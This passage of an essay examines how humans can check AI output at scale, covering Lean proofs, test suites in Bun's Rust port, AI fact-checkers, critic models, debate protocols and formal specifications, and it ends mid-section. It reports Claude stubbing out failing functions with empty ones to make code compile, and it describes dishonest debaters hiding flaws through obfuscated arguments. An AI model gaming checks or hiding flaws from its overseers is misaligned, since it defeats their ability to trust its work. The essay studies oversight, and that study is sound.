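A theorem's statement is already its specification, so mathematics is a natural place to use certificates. Mathematicians got a lot to check in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems.

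It isn't clear how many of the results have certificates. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow, but gives no count.

For a theorem with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to read the Lean statement and any new definitions it uses, to confirm that they express the theorem in the manuscript. The mathematician should also have Lean list the assumptions behind the proof, since an author could add an unproved one. These checks take no longer for a 200-page proof than for a two-page one, unless the theorem with the longer proof takes more definitions to state. Without a Lean proof, a referee has to read the whole argument.

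Suppose each manuscript has one main theorem, and it takes 40 hours to referee a manuscript but two hours to check a Lean statement. Refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take 28,880 hours. The total would fall to about 15,200 hours if half of them had Lean proofs, and to 1,444 hours if all of them did. So most of the saving depends on formalizing nearly all the manuscripts. Even then, effort grows with the number of theorems, because each has its own statement to read.

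OpenAI concedes that some of the unformalized results could contain errors. It has promised to fix them quickly and will publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public. These results need more caution because they come from thousands of attempts, so there were many chances for a bad proof to go unnoticed.

Checking a major mathematical result usually takes months or years, and independent assessment had barely begun a day after the release. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the major claims as unconfirmed. One is a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the results.

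Experts have had more time to examine an earlier batch, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* from August 2026, which has a Lean certificate for each of its ten results. Experts who went through the almost 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. A kernel can't detect this kind of error, because borrowing an idea doesn't make a proof less valid. Someone who only wants to use a theorem may not care, but a journal editor would need an expert to read the manuscript.

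### Tests as a weaker certificate

Most software has tests instead of a formal specification. A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. A machine can rerun a set of tests at any time, just as it can recheck a proof, but the tests cover only the cases that their authors included.

Jarred Sumner relied heavily on tests when he had Claude translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the Zig version had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days. The translation added about a million lines to the project, so even if he had read day and night, he would have had less than one second for each line. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he is not a neutral source.

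Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, sees this as crucial because it let the tests define what the new version had to do. On one operating system, the suite ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version once it passed the whole suite on every platform. No tests were missing from the final run, and he confirmed that none were skipped.

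Earlier in the project, the only goal was to make the code compile, and Claude met it partly by replacing functions that caused errors with empty ones. Tests that use those functions can expose this.

People also did some reading. Sumner read the guide that set out how to translate each Zig pattern, watched the models' output for most of the 11 days, and compared much of the new code with the old. Other copies of Claude reviewed every change, and as part of his review Sumner checked that they were catching discrepancies. The tests therefore don't fully explain how well the translation went.

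By July 2026, two months after the merge, the developers had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Claude had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished builds. The program worked in development builds, but in finished builds some web pages no longer updated correctly when a programmer edited them. In another, text in a certain encoding crashed the program if it had an odd number of bytes. A third reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

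Developers choose tests to cover the problems they have thought of, so passing all 1.4 million checks is weak evidence about other problems. The last Zig version of Bun, which the developers tested with the same suite, had at least 128 bugs that the new version fixes. The rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 460,000 only if the checks were random draws from what users do with Bun.

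The developers have since added *fuzzing*, in which a program generates unusual inputs and looks for crashes. It has completed 100 billion runs of the parts of Bun that read code and data files, and has led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. The amount of human effort depends on how many bugs the fuzzer finds, so reviewers spend no time on bugs it misses.

Bun's new language, Rust, does provide a proof of one property. Its compiler rejects ordinary code that uses memory after releasing it or releases it twice, errors that had caused many of Bun's crashes. Programmers can suspend these rules in blocks marked "unsafe", which contain about 4% of Bun's Rust code. As long as those blocks are sound, nobody has to read the other 96% to look for these errors.

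Tests are unusually well suited to checking a translated program, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Someone who asks a model for a new program has no old one to compare it with, and must write the tests or approve ones the model writes. If each new feature needs its own tests, that effort grows with the number of features.

### Which outputs have a specification

A person can leave the checking to a kernel only if a formal specification captures what they want. Such a specification is possible for sorting, cryptography, programs that decode messages or enforce access rules, and timetables that must avoid clashes. Hickey recommends starting with such self-contained components. For large, tangled systems, Hickey would keep the existing code and verify parts of it in the language it already uses. Liang also exempts work that a machine can check from the linear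 bound.

Most prose makes claims about the world, and a proof can establish only what follows from its assumptions. If a report says that a trial enrolled 412 patients, a program can confirm that the number matches a registry entry, but no proof can show that the hospital counted its patients correctly. Other requirements have no formal definition to check against. A summary of a hospital record should include whatever matters for the patient's care, and clinicians can recognise an important omission even if they can't write a rule that catches every one.

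A machine can still check some relations between the statements in a report. It can recalculate totals and percentages, and once somebody has translated the statements into logic, it can find contradictions such as the five-member committee's six votes. But someone has to confirm that each formula means the same as the sentence it came from. To do this for all 2,000 claims in a report, a person has to read the whole report, and they still won't have looked at any of the evidence.

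## The view that other AI systems can do the reading

Most of what people ask models to write has no specification that it could be proved to meet, so something has to read it. People who favour *AI checkers*, models that look for errors in another model's output, agree but think the reader can be a model. Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, with a tick from Claude, Gemini and GPT beside each. Someone who trusted the ticks would spend the same few seconds on a report of 20,000 claims as on one of 200. How far people should trust the ticks depends on how many errors the checkers miss.

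### Fact-checkers that search for evidence

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a method of automatic fact-checking that later work followed. They split model-written biographies into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and had people mark whether Wikipedia supported each one. A biography of 110 to 155 words contained 26 to 41 facts on average, and checking it cost about $4. They then built a program that looked up each fact in Wikipedia and had a language model judge it. The program scored 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

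The program's estimate of the share of supported facts was within 2% of the human figure, but this is weak evidence that it classified individual facts correctly. If 58 of 100 facts are supported, a program that wrongly accepts ten and wrongly rejects ten also reports 58, despite making 20 errors. A close estimate is good enough for ranking models, but correcting a report requires accurate judgments of individual facts.

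SAFE, a program from 2024, searches the web instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, drops those it classifies as irrelevant, and runs about five searches for each remaining fact. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports the objection that the relevance step also discards many checkable claims. The critics' program, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and uses the neighbouring sentences to interpret each one.

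In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the program SAFE gave the same verdict as people on 84.5% of 786 facts from biographies. It took almost 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per response. BAFE, a newer program, matched people's verdicts on 89.3% with a single search per fact, and cost less than a seventh as much.

A high rate of agreement can hide missed errors, which matter most to someone relying on the checker. If 2% of the claims in a report are wrong, a program that approves everything agrees with the truth 98% of the time. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, therefore measured how many unsupported claims each checker passed as supported. The table gives their results on a human-labelled test set. The numbers of searches are averages over two test sets.

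| Checker | Searches per response | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 42% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 36% |

FIRE keeps searching until it can judge a claim. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence, then extracts and judges all the claims together. EAVer, the new system, groups claims about the same person or event and rates its confidence in each claim. It searches only for groups that contain a low-confidence claim, and saves what it finds so that later claims can use the same evidence. Sharing sources in this way cuts searches by about 80% compared with VeriFastScore.

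EAVer's confidence is an imperfect guide to where it should search. On the other test set, it judged 85% of its high-confidence claims correctly, 67% of its medium-confidence ones and 80% of its low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that obscure names lead to precise searches, while familiar topics return pages that are easy to misread. For example, a page about Einstein may mention both the 1921 Nobel Prize and its presentation in 1922.

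If EAVer did equally well on a report of 1,000 claims with 20 wrong, about seven errors would get through, and about 70 in a report ten times as long. No person would have read anything, so human effort would not grow with length at all. But the checking would only reduce the errors, not eliminate them. These figures probably understate what machines can do now, because EAVer runs on a small open model, the older programs ran on GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 had no access to search.

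Many checkers only compare a sentence with the source it cites. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out that this misses every claim without a citation, and that a cited source can support a claim and still be wrong. Its own checker looks for outside evidence on each statement. Even this approach has a limit, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Their checker can compare a scientific claim with published papers, but it cannot run an experiment when the papers don't address the claim or disagree about it.

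### What machine checking costs

*VEX-Bench* reports that an AI agent's fact-check of an article costs 17.9 cents on average, compared with 1.45 cents for generating the article. Overall, checking costs 12.4 times as much as generating, and the ratio ranges from 3.6 to 169 depending on which model wrote the article. The articles are deliberate misinformation, so an ordinary report may be cheaper to check.

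The price matters more than the ratio to someone deciding whether to check a report by hand. At $30 an hour, 17.9 cents buys about 21 seconds of a person's time. Even a careful machine check that cost a hundred times as much as generation would often be far cheaper than a human reading.

The agent could not settle every claim, because some fabricated articles attributed claims to real institutions in ways that nobody could verify without consulting an expert or seeing unpublished data. A person has to deal with such claims or leave them out.

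### Critics that write objections

A *critic model* writes objections to an output, such as "this loop never reads the last record", and a person decides whether each one is right. This approach assumes that flaws are much easier to confirm than to find.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people look for flaws in summaries, with and without a model's criticisms. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. The criticisms also helped with summaries that other people had written to be misleading. The study suggested that models can detect some flaws that they don't mention in their criticisms, so a person who reads only the criticisms would miss those flaws.

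McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic model at OpenAI to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those of human contractors 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than the contractors did. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. However, it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a person into changing correct code. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

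Both studies used models that are now old, and they measured how many flaws people found, not how people's effort grew with the length of the work. As with flags, a longer report gives a person more objections to judge unless errors and false alarms become rarer per claim. An objection may be quicker to judge than a bare flag because it comes with a reason, but this reduces the effort per objection without changing how total effort grows with length. For effort to grow more slowly than the output, a person must be able to settle something about the whole text by looking at a small part of it.

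### Settling a long argument with a short check

Mathematicians know that this is possible for some arguments. The *PCP theorem*, a result from the 1990s about probabilistically checkable proofs, covers any problem whose solutions a computer can check in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that such a solution can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only three bits of it, chosen at random, has a real chance of catching a false one. Repeating the test reduces the chance of a mistake, and the number of repetitions needed for a given level of confidence doesn't depend on the solution's length.

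The rewriting works by spreading every error through the whole text. For example, a simple code can represent a three-bit message by listing, for each of the eight possible groups of its bits (including the empty one), whether the group contains an odd number of ones. Changing one bit of the message changes the entry for every group that includes it, which is four of the eight. One changed bit alters half the list however long the message is, so checking a few random entries will probably reveal the change. The encodings used for the theorem are much shorter, and they also spread out errors in reasoning.

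Building such an encoding requires the exact rules for checking the solution, written as a computer program. As with formal specifications, nobody can write such a program to check whether a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem is false if the check can consult a "black box" such as human judgement. Each error in an ordinary report therefore stays in one place, where a checker who reads three random sentences will almost certainly miss it.

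*Debate* uses an opposing model instead of the encoding. Two models argue about an answer, and a person judges only the point on which they finally disagree. Suppose a model adds up 1,024 invoices of $50 each and claims that they total $51,300, when the correct total is $51,200. A second model, the challenger, disputes the claim.

1. The first model must state a total for each half of the list. It says $25,600 for the first half and $25,700 for the second.
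2. The person checks that these add up to $51,300. They do, so at least one of them must be wrong.
3. The challenger has added up the invoices too, and picks the second half.
4. The first model splits that half in two, and they repeat the process until one invoice is left.

Halving 1,024 ten times leaves one, so the person checks ten small additions and then looks at one invoice. The invoice is for $50, but the first model claimed $150, so the challenger wins. If the original total had been right, an honest first model could have given correct subtotals at every step, and the challenger would have lost whatever it picked. At two minutes per check, the debate takes the person 22 minutes, compared with about 34 hours to look at every invoice. Doubling the length of the list adds one more check, which takes two minutes.

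The first model can also write down every subtotal at once and let the challenger point to the mistake, so that the person checks only one addition or one invoice. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to show that if a fixed network of *s* simple logical operations can compute the answer, a judge can read just log₂ *s* + 3 bits. Those bits contain the challenger's pointer to one operation, its two inputs and its output.

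They also prove that a judge can't do much better. A judge who reads ten bits, choosing each one based on those before, has at most about a thousand positions it could ever read. If the answer depends on every one of *n* inputs, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ *n* bits, or some inputs could never affect the verdict. These results measure the number of bits read, not the time the judge takes, and assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

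A debate settles only the question the person asks. If one invoice is $100 too high and another is $100 too low, the total is still right, and the first model should win a debate about it. To rule out both mistakes, the person has to ask whether every entry is right. A single debate can then expose one wrong entry, which is enough to reject the list. But correcting 20 errors takes 20 such debates, so the effort of repairing an output grows in proportion to the number of errors.

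### Debaters with limited time

The original theory of debate, from 2018, put no limit on the debaters' computation. Real models have limited computation, so an honest one might run out of time before finding the dishonest one's mistake. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest model needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

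In the simplest version, one model writes out its full argument, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the person judges that step. The protocol also lets the parties question separate copies of each model that can't communicate with each other, which makes it harder for a model giving false answers to keep them consistent.

People don't always agree, so in a second version the first model predicts how human raters would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model excludes one study as flawed and predicts that three-quarters of raters would agree. If the opponent objects, raters vote on that one decision, and the first model wins if the result is close enough to three-quarters.

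The number of votes in this version doesn't grow directly with the length of the argument, but it depends on *K*, which limits how much the final result can shift when the raters' opinions shift slightly. With *K* = 1, the protocol as written requires 192 × 150² × ln 100 votes, or about 20 million. The constants were chosen to prove a theorem, and a practical version might need far fewer votes. But *K* can also grow with the number of steps, and if it grows as fast as the square root of that number, the theoretical saving disappears.

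Both versions require an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. The debaters must also be very good at predicting human judgement. People make these judgements during the models' training. When a trained model answers a real question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have its opponent look for flaws, and the user trusts the answer if the opponent raises none. Checking an output then takes no human effort, but the user has to believe that the training worked.

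Debate also relies on at least one of the models telling the truth and being as capable as its opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one model is sometimes enough. Suppose a conclusion rests on thousands of human judgements but would still hold if any 5% of them were wrong. The model can then prove the conclusion through an exchange in which the person checks on the order of 20 judgements (1/0.05), times a factor that depends on the confidence required. The number checked doesn't depend on the total number of judgements. If a single wrong judgement could overturn the conclusion, the person may have to check them all, as in the single-error bound.

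### Arguments that hide their flaws

Requiring a model to write out every step takes a lot of computation and loses the advantage of the invoice debate, where the models expanded only the part in dispute. But when debaters expand arguments as they go, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones. Researchers call this the *obfuscated-argument problem*, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

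*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a dishonest model can win a debate. The model claims that a large number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two secret primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent can quickly show that the number is not prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But the opponent would have to find a factor to identify the false claim, and no known method can do that in a practical time. It has to guess a range, and it will probably guess wrong and lose.

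In *prover-estimator debate*, one model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then chooses one of these claims, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks the claim down further. This repeats until a claim is small enough for a person to check, and the person judges it. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward is larger when the error is larger.

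In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each statement a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't locate the factors either, so it can't tell which of these probabilities is badly off. Whichever statement it chooses is probably true, in which case the estimate was off by only ten percentage points. The estimator can also give the original claim a low probability, because it can tell that the number is not prime. The prover therefore gains very little by confusing its opponent.

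Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this protocol can earn at least a certain average reward against any estimator, provided it can answer every smaller claim in its argument and the argument is *stable*. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the prover's average reward close to the level warranted by its share of right answers, even when the argument is unstable. A correct but unstable argument may lose, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

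An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about the whole. More precisely, if each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing, where *ρ* is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing a sixth of all the studies, chosen at random from the positive ones, would erase the majority. Each positive study would have a one-in-four chance of being reversed, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are. The paper's July 2026 version uses this definition, after three of its authors found that an earlier one had made the main theorem wrong.

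The claim that every statement in a report is right is much less stable, because a single false statement overturns it. If the prover splits such a report into halves, an error in either half makes the whole claim false, so *ρ* is 2. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels. For 1,024 statements split ten times, that is 1/2,048 of the maximum reward in a final round, and it halves whenever the report doubles in length. The person still judges only one small claim per debate, but as the report grows, each debate provides less evidence about whether the prover is honest. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence than to guaranteeing that a report has no errors.

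### Debates judged by people

In the best-known experiments, judges had to answer questions about stories they couldn't read, with help from debaters who could. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, who argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the sessions with a single adviser.

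Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models do the debating in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who read the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the question and its possible answers. Language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

These results show that people can learn something true from two models when one is arguing for a falsehood. They don't show that effort grows with the logarithm of length, because no experiment varied the length of the stories. The judges were also wrong 12% of the time, while the theory assumes a judge who never makes a mistake about a small step. If the judge in the invoice debate had a 1% chance of misjudging each of the 11 checks, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 10%. Finally, the judges had quotations they could trust, but quoting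 a sentence may never settle a dispute about whether a summary omits something important.

### Errors that checkers share

Using several checkers should catch more errors if the checkers make different mistakes. If each one passes 36% of unsupported claims and their mistakes are independent, 13% get past two checkers and 5% get past three. If they all make the same mistakes, 36% get past no matter how many checkers are used.

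Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the wrong options of a four-choice question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Cunningham's three ticks are therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

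Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both writers and checkers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The better the writer, the fewer of its wrong answers the checkers rejected. Stronger checkers usually did better, but when the writer was strong or the problems were very hard, GPT-4o sometimes improved the results no more than a much smaller checker did, and neither helped much. These models are all old, and current checkers are much better, but so are the models whose work they check. Zhou and colleagues also mention research that found checking works particularly well when the writer and checker come from different model families.

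A system that uses the same model in both roles loses this advantage. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one procedure in which a version of SAFE checks the facts in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about clinical and legal cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then combines the results into a verdict on its own answer. The searches bring in outside evidence, but if the model misunderstands the case, that mistake can affect both the answer and the verdict.

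### Checking the checker

A person could audit an AI checker once and then rely on it for many outputs, as people do with a proof kernel. But a checker's most serious failure is passing a wrong claim, and good outputs contain few wrong claims to test it on. To conclude with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 5% of errors, the auditor must see it catch 59 in a row. If 2% of claims are wrong, finding 59 errors means reading about 2,950 claims, which takes 98 hours at two minutes each. Planting errors would be quicker, but planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones models make.

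The auditor also has to know which claims are wrong. Huang and colleagues concluded from their experts' mistakes that specialists' labels can't serve as a fixed answer key for research reports. Their alternative, *audit-then-score*, treats the labels as provisional. When a checker's verdict differs from a label, the checker can submit its evidence, and the label changes if that evidence is stronger than the evidence for the label. This corrects human mistakes that a checker detects, but if the people and the checker make the same mistake, the label stays wrong.

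An audit also goes out of date when the writing model changes, even if the checker stays the same. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a checker audited on a weaker model's mistakes will miss more of a stronger model's. And unlike a proof kernel, an AI checker can pass a wrong claim by chance, given enough versions of it. If the checker has a 36% chance of passing each wrong version and judges each one independently, it will pass at least one of five versions 89% of the time.

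## Whether the specification stays short and right

A machine-checked proof can spare people from reading an output, but somebody still has to approve the specification. Proofs therefore save human effort only if the specification grows more slowly than the output. The specification must also match what the person meant, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tests have the same two weaknesses, since somebody has to approve the expected results.

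### Specification, code and proof in verified systems

The best-known verified programs are older than language models, and people wrote their specifications and proofs by hand. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. CompCert is a compiler that translates programs written in C into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves what each program does. Donaldson (2026) uses both in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* to show how long proofs can get. *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Memory Management* (2023) describes a much smaller case, the part of the Zephyr operating system that allocates memory to programs.

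| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 4,900 | about 165,000 |
| CompCert | about 6,000 | about 4,000 | about 32,000 |
| Zephyr memory allocator | about 400 | counted with the proof | about 34,000, including specification |

The proofs are far longer than the code, but nobody has to read them. Human effort depends on how the specification compares with the code, and for seL4 and CompCert the saving in reading is small, far less than in Hickey's example of 25 lines of specification for 5,000 lines of code. If a line of specification takes twice as long to understand as a line of C, reading seL4's specification takes longer than reading its code. This comparison slightly understates the saving, because the specification uses simpler concepts and is only a third as long as the code when both are in the same notation. Still, seL4's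 developers benefited more from a better guarantee than from reduced reading. Early use had turned up 16 defects in the C code, and the proof then exposed 144.

Other projects needed even more text per line of code. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification: Specification is the New Bottleneck* (2012) reports up to three annotations per line of code for Microsoft's Hyper-V, and 7,700 tokens of annotation for 2,500 tokens of code in another project. Some of these annotations are hints for the prover rather than requirements, so a person approving the result could skip them.

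These ratios don't show how specifications grow with code, because each comes from one system at one size. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, mentions research on seL4 that found a significant relationship between the size of the specifications and the size of the code. Larger pieces of code therefore tended to have larger specifications, but this doesn't show whether the growth was linear or slower.

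The survey also mentions a finding that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, concludes that designers should use small modules with simple specifications. Splitting a specification of 1,000 lines into ten independent ones of 100 lines would cut the proof work to a tenth, but a person would still have to approve 1,000 lines, plus a description of how the modules fit together. The split would save reading later, because a change to one module would mean rereading 100 lines instead of 1,000.

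### Fixed requirements and accumulating ones

CompCert is also an example of a program that can grow while its specification stays the same. To understand its theorem, a person needs to know what C programs mean and what the machine's instructions do. If the developers add a new optimization, the compiler and its proof get longer, but the compiled program must still do what the C program does.

*SafeJIT* (2026) shows how much extra proof such improvements can require. It describes a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. The first version had 4,400 lines of C and 194,000 lines of proof, or about 45 lines of proof per line of C. The current version has 6,500 lines of C and about 485,000 lines of proof, covering two types of processor, or about 75 lines of proof per line of C. The proof grew fastest where the developers added optimizations. This growth would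 be a serious obstacle if people had to write the proofs, but it matters much less if a model writes them.

Sorting and ports, such as the translation of Bun, also have fixed specifications. Donaldson and his collaborators recently started a project to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. Its specification is the well-defined mathematical function that a model uses to compute its next token, and this stays the same however the software is optimized. Donaldson considers such a clean specification unusual for a large system.

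Software more often grows because people want it to do more. A payroll program that handles a second country needs that country's tax rules, which can't be derived from the first country's. Suppose each new feature takes 400 lines of code and ten lines of specification. A program with 50 features then has 20,000 lines of code and 500 of specification, and one with 500 features has 200,000 and 5,000. At 20 minutes per line of specification, approval takes about 167 hours for the smaller program and 1,667 for the larger. Reading the code at two minutes per line would take four times as long in both cases, so the specification reduces the effort, but the effort still grows linearly with the length of the code.

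A person can always shorten a specification by requiring less of the software. Someone who only wants to know that one program can't read another's memory could approve a short statement of that property and ignore the rest of seL4's specification. This may be all they need, but the proof would no longer rule out other faults. Comparing specification lengths across projects is therefore fair only if the specifications require about as much.

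### Preferences that surface late

Liang argues that for novel tasks, the specification has to grow in proportion to the task. In his model, a task of *E* decisions contains a certain amount of intent, *I*, which is the information needed to say what the person wants in every decision. The agent can infer an amount *M* from what it already knows, so the person has to supply the rest:

specification effort = *I* − *M* ≈ *νE*,

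where *ν* is the share of decisions that are novel. If *ν* is 10%, a task of 200 decisions leaves 20 for the person to specify, and a task of 2,000 leaves 200.

Some very large tasks have very short goals, but Liang argues that most people who set such goals have *latent preferences*, which they discover only when they see what the agent proposes. Liang's example is an instruction to take $10,000 and build an app that brings in $100,000 a year. The instruction is no longer for a complicated app than for a simple one, and the result is easy to check. But the person may not want an app that is legally doubtful, loses its income after six months, or serves a market they can't support. Each reaction adds to the specification, and a more complicated project prompts more reactions. Liang accepts that effort is constant when the person has no such preferences, as when a program searches for the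 best settings for another program.

Some evidence suggests that requests leave out this much. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, studied about 200 bugs from each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 148 difficult Python tasks. Experienced programmers judged that more than four-fifths of the bugs would be visible in a plain-English description of what the program does. Of those, 44–47% arose because the request left something open. For example, a program might drop records that the user expected to keep, or return a substitute value where the user wanted an error message. A proof based on the original request could not have caught these bugs, because the request allowed both choices.

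However, this study used hidden tests in place of a user, and some of their requirements were arbitrary. One task was to log deleted files, and its tests required a particular logging function that the request didn't mention.

The best reply to Liang is that one instruction can settle many decisions. "Every page requires a login" covers a thousand pages as easily as ten. The conventions of a trade settle other decisions without anyone stating them, and people can reuse a specification from one project in the next, as LARK does with its description of a chip. Liang responds that hierarchy "compresses the *description* of intent, not the *quantity*". That is true, but people spend their time on the description. Liang also suggests, without deriving it, that even with hierarchy the specification would grow at least as fast as *E* raised to a power slightly below 1. If the power were 0.9, effort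 would be sub-linear, but a task ten times as large would still need about eight times as much specification.

The number of exceptions to the general rules matters more. If 5% of pages should be open to everyone, somebody has to identify 50 pages on a site with 1,000 and 500 on a site with 10,000. With general rules, effort grows more slowly than the project only if the share of decisions the rules leave open falls as the project grows. In a port, that share is close to zero from the start. It might also fall during a long project if the agent remembers the person's earlier answers and applies them to similar decisions. There is less reason to expect this in a new product for new customers, because each part can provoke reactions that earlier parts didn't. Liang is probably right about such products, but he assumes that the share of novel decisions is fixed and has not measured it in projects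 of different sizes.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even experts get specifications wrong. During the first stage of the seL4 proof, the developers made about 300 changes to the main specification and 200 to a more detailed one, and about half of these changes related to mistakes in the design or its algorithms. The proof helped reveal these mistakes because it fails when the specification and the design below it disagree. This safeguard is weaker when one model writes both the specification and the code. If the model misunderstands the request, both may contain the same mistake, and the proof will succeed.

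*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties that people often treat as one when they call a program verified: the verifier accepts the proof, the proof is tied to a separately defined specification, and the specification captures what the user asked for. A program can have the first property without the second, or the first two without the third.

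To measure the gap between the first two, they rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones had a proof tied to a separately defined specification. On two other sets of problems, the figures were 2.3% and 2.7%.

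Most of the difference arose because 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval samples had no "ensures" line like the two in the sorting example, so Dafny had proved only basic facts, such as that the program eventually stops. The model was following an example in its instructions that also had no such line. That example listed the expected results as tests, which Dafny assumes are true during verification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single verification rate, not the system they rebuilt.

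They caution that a missing tie doesn't by itself show that a specification is empty. A programmer can write a meaningful requirement directly in an "ensures" line without referring to a separate definition, and the test would reject it. On HumanEval, this could apply to at most the 3.4% of accepted samples that had an "ensures" line with no tie. The test can also accept a specification that is too weak. In one of their examples, a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a number that isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes, and its proof is tied to a named specification.

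Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose proof lacks the tie. They tested it on two sets of problems in the language Rust. In the first set, 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11.48%) failed hidden tests, and in the second, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. An incomplete specification is one likely explanation, but the failures could also come from the translation into Rust, the code that connects a program to its tests, or mistakes in the tests themselves.

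They then applied stricter checks to the 1,316 verified samples from the second set that had passed the tests, including whether the specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Only 535 (41%) passed every check. A weak specification does no immediate harm if the program is right, but it becomes dangerous when somebody later changes the program and relies on the proof to catch mistakes.

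Nobody reviewed these specifications before the tests ran, so the results don't show how often a careful reviewer would miss a bad one. But they suggest that anyone who approves specifications for such a system needs to check them carefully.

### Specifications that models write

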